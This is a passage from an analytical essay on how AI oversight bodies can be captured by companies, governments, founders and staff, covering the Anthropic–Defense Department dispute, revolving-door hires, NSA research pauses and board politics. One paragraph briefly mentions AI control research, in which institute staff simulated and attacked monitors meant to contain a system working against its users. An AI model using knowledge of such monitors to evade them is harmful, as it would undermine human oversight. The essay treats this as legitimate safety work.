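OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team (Dina, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, 2026). His present title comes from *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. OpenAI announced Driscoll's appointment on 2 November, two months after he left the Pentagon (Carter, *OpenAI hires ex-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll two months after Pentagon exit*, 2026). *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (Financial News, 2026) lists the moves by Liddell and Sunak.

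Clifford's move to Anthropic drew the most criticism. He had resigned from his unpaid post as the government's AI adviser about a year earlier, according to a Guardian summary carried by AInauten's *Architect of British government's AI strategy joins Anthropic*. An opinion article, openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI*, argued that British start-ups would now compete for government contracts against a man with the phone number of every senior politician who matters. The government had given him that access so he could champion British companies.

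All five held senior political or policy posts, so the companies presumably gained contacts and knowledge of government more than technical skill. Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent study is a poor guide to such people because it is mainly concerned with officials who exchange lax supervision for a job, and none of the five routinely passed or failed a company's products. A more relevant worry is that officials still in government will listen more sympathetically to companies that employ their former colleagues.

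Paul Christiano worked for a US government body that tests AI models, and reports differ on whether he still worked there when he joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that the US AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety in April 2024. His biography on the website of NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, says that he would design and conduct tests of the most advanced models. According to Financial News, he gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust when he took the institute job. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

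The OpenAI Foundation's announcement describes him in the present tense as a senior technical adviser at the centre. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he "served" in that role, which suggests he had left. Financial News reported that he had left the centre but still advised a government safety office in the Commerce Department. The centre is itself part of that department, so this may be a confused account of the same job. The foundation's statement is the most direct evidence, and it implies that he held both positions at once, at least at first. It is unclear whether he still holds the government post.

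The foundation also said that he would take no part in the government's work on OpenAI or in any government evaluations of AI models. The exclusion from all evaluations matters because an OpenAI director would have an obvious conflict of interest when testing Anthropic's or Google's models. These limits don't seem to stop him from advising on general standards, which could affect OpenAI as much as a test of its own models would.

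People can also lose a government post because they once worked for a company. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the American centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department reversed its decision while Burns was still being onboarded. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, Burns had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Fall resigned within about three months. By November the centre had been renamed again and its staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

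### Are AI safety rules themselves a product of capture?

Some critics think that companies have captured the whole project of AI safety regulation, whoever staffs the agencies. Dickinson argues that rules written for a particular technology protect the companies that already dominate it, as Stigler would expect. Large companies can also more easily afford to comply. If outside testing costs every developer $20 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion and all the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million.

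Capture can also affect which dangers the rules cover. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with harms to users' thinking and mental health, such as addiction and the loss of skills. They attribute this partly to companies' commercial interests and the industry's dominance of academic research. But they acknowledge that their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception, and they also give more innocent reasons, such as that violent or illegal content is easier to detect than a slow loss of skill. Yew and Judge, as summarised by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about safety can steer governments toward voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

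These arguments predict different behaviour. Companies that want rules to keep out rivals would ask for strict, binding ones, while companies that want to be left alone would ask for few rules or voluntary ones. The public record fits the second prediction somewhat better. In the articles that Birhane and colleagues examined, the two most frequent justifications for doing what the industry wanted were that regulation stifles innovation and that it creates red tape. Curi reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) that OpenAI enlarged its policy team as efforts to regulate AI intensified, which fits either prediction. A company might also support a rule it already meets and oppose the others, so its general position is weak evidence of its stance on any one rule.

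The usual reply is that agencies need expertise, and few people outside the companies have worked on the most advanced models. Dickinson agrees that agencies turn to industry because they lack knowledge, and concludes that governments should rely on courts and general law instead of special rules. But courts would face much the same difficulty, because a judge deciding whether a developer had been careless would need expert witnesses, many of whom would have worked for AI companies.

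Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, gives an example of what such experts can do in government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that when the institute began research on AI control (ways to contain a system that might be working against its users), no developer had such defences in place, so his colleagues had to simulate them and then attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving is describing his own team's work, but an institute that only followed the industry's priorities would have been unlikely to begin this research before developers had such defences.

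The case for relying on industry expertise is strongest for running tests, which requires practical experience that only a few companies can provide. It is weaker for deciding which harms to test for and how much risk to accept. Universities and civil-society groups already give regulators more research per page than companies do. An agency can also hire a former OpenAI engineer to run a test and have someone else set the pass mark.

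## Pressure from governments

Governments can press AI developers and their overseers in ways that investors cannot. They can stop other companies from dealing with a developer, require it to get a licence before selling abroad, dismiss the officials who test its models, or classify the test results. In February 2026 the US government used some of these powers against Anthropic after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for every lawful purpose.

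| Lever | What the government does | What the target stands to lose | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Sets conditions for buying, or stops buying | Sales and reputation | The company, if the government broke the law or the contract; nobody has a right to the next contract |
| Security designation | Excludes a company's products from sensitive systems | Sales to the government and its contractors | The company, in a federal court |
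| Export controls | Requires a licence to sell abroad or share technology with foreigners | Foreign sales, and foreign employees' access to their own work | The company, mostly to the agency that made the decision |
| Dismissal | Removes members of a public body | Their posts, and sometimes the body's ability to act | The dismissed official |
| Secrecy rules | Limits information to people with security clearance | The overseers' access to evidence | Almost nobody, since US courts rarely review a refusal of clearance |
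| A share or seat | Takes a stake that carries a veto or a director | Control over some decisions | Usually nobody, once the owners have agreed |

Export controls can take effect very quickly. In April 2025 the US government told the chip maker Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia warned investors of up to $5.5 billion in charges. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of government agencies' actions, so a company in Nvidia's position has little choice but to negotiate.

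### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and had no technical means of stopping it.

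In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

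Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply national defence. Hegseth was thus threatening to label Anthropic a danger to the military while also treating it as indispensable.

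Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determination, based on a four-page memo by Michael, followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

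The $200 million agreement averaged about $8 million a month, roughly 0.15% of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so losing it would have done little harm. The ban on dealing with contractors threatened far more harm. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its revenue from defence-related customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

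### Two courts, two rulings

The Department of War sent Anthropic two letters, each invoking a different law, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 defence provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
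| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Interim order | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had punished it without first giving it a hearing. She noted that nobody in the department had recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. The department had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government dropped that argument after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once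 the department had installed it. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The Washington court reached the opposite result under the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, that the department can't keep using an old version forever, and that the law covers such manipulation whatever the motive.

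Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms, because the law lists the word alongside others such as "sabotage". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Katsas's court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about motive. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for its punishment, while the Washington majority found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The record contains evidence of both motives. In his memo, Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", but he also listed the limits themselves as a risk.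 Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, but after weeks of press coverage and a long essay in which Amodei called for strict limits on both uses.

The government's best argument is about the military's dependence on its suppliers. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful missions. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department phone it in real time to ask for exceptions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

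Anthropic replied that it knew best what Claude could do safely, that the department had worked under the same limits for two years, and that it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides accept that the department may buy its AI elsewhere. According to Lin, the government may choose its suppliers as any customer may, but it may not use its sovereign power to punish a critic by cutting it off from other companies. The law she applied did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on matters unrelated to the military.

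After the two rulings, the department may still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's decision bars the wider boycott and most of the government-wide ban. In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation would not stick, and so far they have been about half right. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse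 (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

How quickly a court acts matters as much as its final ruling. Lin suspended the measures 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, while in Washington the exclusion has stayed in force. Suppose a designation costs a developer $200 million a month. The developer loses $200 million if a court suspends the designation after one month, but $4 billion if it takes 20 months to win. A company with six months of cash would have had to give in long before then.

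### The part of Anthropic's board and trust

In Lin's account of the facts, Amodei and his head of policy, Sarah Heck, dealt with the government. The account does not mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though the directors or trustees may have discussed the refusal privately. Anthropic told the court that dropping the two limits would erode the purpose it was founded for, and the trust exists to protect that purpose.

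The company also held the right to appeal. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that, under the 2018 law, a party notified of its exclusion has 60 days to ask the Washington court for a review. If Amodei had accepted Hegseth's terms, there would have been no exclusion to challenge. Trustees who thought he was wrong to accept would have had only three days to act through the directors they elect.

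A government can therefore defeat an oversight body without approaching any of its members. It only has to attach such a high financial cost to a decision that the company's managers or directors abandon it. Anthropic's managers held firm, but they had rich investors and a product in great demand. By October the political risk was prominent enough in the company's share prospectus that *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) included it in the headline. Directors who must protect the value of a listed company now have a reason to consider the president's reaction before they restrict what a model may do.

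### Requests and voluntary commitments

The government kept some of its ties with Anthropic. In April 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, began using the company's Mythos model, according to news reports that Lin cited. The agency later wanted the company's help keeping a different kind of work under control.

Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Neither company had publicly confirmed the request by 4 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and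 Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

VandeHei thought it unclear whether all the companies had complied. Reuters reported on the same day that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November. Reuters also reported that the NSA is considering broader rules, as summarised in Chinese by 杨 (2026) in *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制*. Researchers would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would review any major code-breaking discovery made with AI. The proposals would also limit how far commercial users can search for weaknesses in encryption, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

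There are good reasons for such a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. A foreign government might steal unfinished research on how to exploit those weaknesses. A safety committee might have ordered the same pause. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that the United States can't monopolise mathematical discoveries and that foreign companies would still be free to do the same research.

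A request is harder to challenge than an order. Anthropic could sue over its designation because Hegseth had signed a determination that gave reasons and cited a law. A company that agrees to a private request has no such decision to challenge in court, and its board may have no document to examine. The government could also influence an oversight body by deciding which members receive security clearances. If OpenAI's safety committee had to vote on a model with code-breaking abilities, members without clearance might not be allowed to see the main evidence.

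VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He considers this sensible, since no other federal agency has the skills. If his account is right, part of the US government already blocks releases, a power Congress never formally gave to the civilian testing centre. Outsiders can't apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture to these decisions, because they don't know which models the administration rejected or why.

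The White House has published more about the voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose responsibilities include the NSA, leads Trump's task force on the subject.

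The accord came four days after the Washington court upheld Anthropic's exclusion. A commitment is less voluntary when the government has recently shown that it can exclude a company that refuses. The timing doesn't show that anyone signed out of fear, though, and the companies may have wanted common rules.

### Dismissals and new remits

Governments have more direct control over public overseers, and a change of government can alter a body's purpose even if its staff stay. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after Labour won a general election. Ministers said it would focus on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. When the Trump administration renamed the US institute in June 2025, it kept the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and told the institute to assess foreign AI systems and guard against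 burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

Ministers created both bodies and are entitled to change their priorities, and voters could read the new remits, so a narrower remit alone does not make either change capture. The US centre later lost a director over his past job at Anthropic, which is more troubling because it suggests that officials judged a tester by his connection to a company in dispute with the government.

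A government can also stop a body from working by leaving its seats empty. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counter-terrorism programmes, including surveillance, has five seats and needs three members to make official decisions. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. That left one Republican, too few for the board to act, so the White House did not need to appoint members who would vote its way. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in a district court that May, but within weeks an appeals court suspended the order that would have let them return.

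Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, had stronger legal protection. Congress allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. Trump dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these. A district judge ordered her reinstatement, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court blocked the order in *Trump v. Slaughter* while it considered whether to overturn the 1935 decision.

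Officials who challenge their dismissal can therefore miss a year or more of decisions even if they eventually win. Those who remain in office also see what happened to their colleagues. If a government could dismiss members of an AI commission for one unwelcome vote, it would have much the same power over them as Chen's chief executive had over her when he controlled her reappointment.

### What political pressure did to the Federal Reserve

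The US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, is one of the few independent bodies where the effect of political pressure can be measured. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest on the securities it owns. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) explains that these rules exist because a president who controlled the Fed could stimulate the economy before every election and leave the country to deal with the damage afterwards.

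Thomas Drechsel's *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024) uses archives to count personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six. Most such contacts are innocent, so Drechsel uses a well-documented case to separate political pressure from other influences in a statistical model of the economy. Before the 1972 election, Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low, and the White House tapes recorded some of their conversations.

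He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises prices by roughly 7 to 8% over the following decade, or about 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points of extra inflation a year. He found no lasting benefit to output or employment. The exact figure is uncertain because the estimate depends heavily on one president and one chairman, in years when price controls and oil shocks also affected inflation.

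Burns had secure tenure, and Nixon never dismissed him, but this did not make him immune to private meetings and appeals to loyalty. An AI council could be just as exposed, and the harm would be harder to detect because nobody publishes a measure of AI risk comparable to the monthly inflation figures.

### State shares with board seats

China's government has a more permanent way to influence companies. State bodies buy about 1% of an important subsidiary of an internet company, and the shares come with special rights. In April 2021 a company owned by state entities, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's parent company. The stake let the buyer appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose a government official. State investors took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in 2023.

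The Chinese state got a third of the board seats for 1% of the shares. One director in three can't win a vote alone, but he hears about plans before managers carry them out, and his colleagues know that his employer also regulates the company. The state already had great power over these companies before it bought shares, so it is difficult to tell how much the seats added.

The United States has begun to take stakes in companies too. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto some plant closures and appoint one director. Two months later, the government agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel without a board seat. The golden share gives it more formal power than the larger Intel stake, so the rights attached to a state's share matter more than its size. The sovereign funds that have invested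 in Anthropic have no known right to appoint a director.

### Democratic direction or capture

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection to treating governments as captors, because the public didn't elect Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors either. Caputo wants AI companies to give their safety teams the kind of protection that independent agencies have, but still thinks oversight by a responsible government would serve humanity better.

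The objection is right that much government pressure isn't capture. Suppose Congress passed a law requiring every AI company with a military contract to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic's trust would have less influence over the company's products, but nobody would have captured it. The law would treat Anthropic and its rivals alike, courts could review it, and a later Congress could repeal it.

The democratic argument is weaker when officials act against one company in a way that benefits themselves. The limit on mass surveillance protected Americans from their own government, so the government had a conflict of interest in deciding whether to remove it, much as a developer does when deciding whether to drop a safety test. Winning an election also doesn't authorise officials to exceed their legal powers, and Lin found that Hegseth had exceeded his. The argument is weaker still for secret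 decisions, because voters can't judge a model review they don't know about.

In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware pressured OpenAI's nonprofit, a private overseer, with a very different effect. They too could have sued the company, and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake. But they were enforcing the charitable purpose OpenAI had chosen for itself, they published their conditions, and those conditions strengthened the nonprofit's control over the company's board. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this was the opposite of capture because it moved the overseer toward its purpose. A future attorney general could still misuse the same powers, for example by threatening to sue unless the nonprofit dropped an unrelated policy.

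The Defense Department's pressure on Anthropic has not led to capture either, because the company kept both limits. The pressure may have affected other companies more. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment. Amodei called the safeguards in that agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, but he runs a competing company. Showing that the government had captured another developer's overseers would require evidence that directors thought a military use was unsafe and approved it anyway because of what had happened to Anthropic.

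## Founders, staff and networks inside AI companies

A small group of founders or employees can also steer an oversight body from inside the company if they act together. Engineers with rare skills can threaten to leave. People who owe their jobs to one leader tend to back that leader in a dispute. Once a group holds three of the five seats on a council that elects its own members, it can fill the other two with people who share its views.

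Whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the council of five can release a model, release it with restrictions, or halt it, and its members rank these options as follows.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | Release | Restrict | Halt |
| Two members | Restrict | Halt | Release |
| Chen | Halt | Release | Restrict |

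Chen ranks restrictions last because she thinks they won't work and will only reassure the public. A majority prefers release to restrictions (3–2), restrictions to a halt (4–1), and a halt to release (3–2). If the council votes on two options at a time, the option introduced last wins. A chief executive who wants a release would therefore have the council choose between restrictions and a halt first, and then between the winner, restrictions, and release. A chair who wants a halt would have the council choose between release and restrictions first.

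Members can protect themselves if they see the whole agenda in advance. The two who rank release last could vote for a halt in the first round, even though they prefer restrictions, and the halt would then beat release.

### OpenAI's founders and the departures of 2020

Founders can work around a board by making private promises to each other. Altman, for example, privately promised to resign if Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever both asked him to. Farrow and Marantz write that he made the promise in exchange for the title of chief executive, and that he had in effect appointed "his own shadow board". Brockman called the promise "purely altruistic" and told them that Altman had volunteered it despite objections from both Brockman and Sutskever.

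The pact gave two of Altman's subordinates a power over his job that the other directors knew nothing about, though it looked like an extra check on him. It was also useless in the November 2023 dispute, because Sutskever and Brockman took opposite sides and would never have invoked it together. Even if they had, nobody could have enforced the promise.

A broken promise is also part of the story of Anthropic's origins. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher at OpenAI, put this clause at the top of a ranked list of safety demands during the negotiations with Microsoft, and Altman agreed to protect it. According to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. Altman denied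 that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this. The 2019 memo on Microsoft's approval rights supports Amodei's account of the contract, but it doesn't confirm that the conversation took place.

Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman accused him and his sister Daniela of plotting a coup, and said a senior executive had told him so. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied it, and Altman then denied having made the accusation. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". In 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic.

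The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that the organisation then stops hearing their complaints. The Amodeis' exit created a rival with a different system of oversight, but OpenAI lost a group senior enough to read a contract and confront the chief executive about it.

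Other safety staff left in later years. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on AGI risks and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. He could not speak for everyone who had resigned. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reported another senior departure in July 2026, after several former OpenAI staff had moved to Anthropic.

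### Arguments over founder control

OpenAI's founders disagreed early on about whether one of them should control it. At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that they had started the company partly because they believed no one person should be in charge of AGI, according to the California television station KION. He said Elon Musk wanted "total control" of any for-profit arm at first and promised to reduce it later. Altman doubted this because, in his experience, the leaders of successful start-ups rarely give up power. Altman also said Musk wanted this control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Sutskever, who had admired Musk, testified that the push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to Fortune (2026).

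Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so he had reason to describe Musk this way. But his remark about start-up leaders applies equally to himself and to Anthropic's founders, whose single share carries 50.1% of the general votes.

The case for founder control is that founders can turn down money that investors would take. Anthropic's leaders refused the Defense Department's terms in February 2026 at a possible cost of billions of dollars. But they did so before the listing gave them that share, so they evidently didn't need it to refuse.

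In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that founders' extra votes become harder to justify over time. A founder's talents may no longer suit the business, and a founder who sells shares bears less of the cost of bad decisions while keeping the power to make them.

For an AI company, that second point also has an advantage. Suppose a decision costs the company $10 billion. Founders who own a tenth of the shares lose $1 billion, but if they have already given away four-fifths of their holding, they lose only $0.2 billion. The smaller loss makes it easier for them to halt a dangerous model, but also to pursue a vanity project, which should worry other shareholders. Whether the public gains depends on what the founders want, and the public can't vote them out if they change their minds.

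### The effective altruism network

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to human survival.

The effective altruism movement's ties to OpenAI's board began with a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, who is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, joined the board that year. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director, was also on the board of a British effective altruism charity.

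After Altman's firing, critics inferred that people who believed in an AI catastrophe had tried to wreck a successful company. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* also stressed McCauley's "deep ties" to the movement, but concluded instead that the nonprofit board had collapsed under the power of money.

The vote to fire Altman gives the network theory limited support. Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, two of the four directors who voted for it, had no comparable ties, and directors of any outlook might have shared Toner's and McCauley's complaints about honesty and oversight.

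Sutskever said that Toner could accept OpenAI's destruction and that she favoured a merger with Anthropic. His account fits the critics' theory better. Anthropic's leaders had ideological and family ties to her predecessor on the board, and the merger would have moved OpenAI's technology to people the network trusted. But Sutskever is the only witness who has publicly described her attitude to the merger.

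The first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust also had links to the movement. Zach Robinson ran the American arm of one of its main umbrella charities. Neil "Buddy" Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Kanika Bahl ran a health charity that GiveWell had supported. After two other trustees left, these three chose two directors who had not made careers in AI safety: Jay Kreps, the head of a data-software company, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

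The trust's later members include a former central banker and a national security specialist. A faction determined to keep control would probably have chosen successors closer to itself, so these appointments are evidence against the fear that a movement took over the trust. They fit at least as well with a different worry, that trustees tend to pick experienced business people whom the company's managers would also welcome.

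### Staff as a check and as a captor

In OpenAI's early years, employees stopped its leaders from pursuing what the company called the "countries plan", which was to raise money by making governments compete for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told Farrow and Marantz that Brockman wanted a prisoner's dilemma in which a country that didn't pay would put itself in danger. Executives discussed the plan with at least one potential donor but dropped it after several employees talked about quitting.

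Page Hedley, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the prospect of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. Clark later co-founded Anthropic and Hedley campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, so neither is neutral, but the reporters also cite documents from the time. In this case a few employees were enough to stop the plan, probably because OpenAI was small and had little to lose by dropping it.

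Leaders can also keep worried employees from leaving by making promises. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike told The New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said the team received 1–2%. When Leike complained, Murati told him that the commitment had never been realistic. Researchers believed that OpenAI kept its better chips for profitable work, which the company disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

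Google's staff helped to end a council that was set up to advise the company on the ethics of AI. In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to this Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which had no power to stop a product. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google then told Vox that it was ending the council, nine days after announcing it and before it had held a meeting.

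The petitioners reasonably argued that an ethics council should not include someone they saw as hostile to people AI might harm. Others could reply that a council for a product used by everyone needs conservatives too. The staff objected to one member, and Google abolished all eight seats. When a body exists only by the company's choice, managers can easily end a dispute over its membership by abolishing it.

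Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, using the same power against the board that a few employees had used against the countries plan. Whether such pressure is a check or a step toward capture depends on which way it pushes the company and its overseers, and employees who own shares have a financial reason to mistake one for the other.

Managers can also join a staff campaign. On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked for tools that could slow development if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

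Altman did not sign the petition, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes OpenAI's statement in support. The 394 signers at OpenAI were fewer than one in ten of its employees, and they were not defying their employer. The petition put no direct pressure on any board. Its premise was that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it, and that premise shifts the decision from company overseers to governments.

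### Three dismissals at OpenAI

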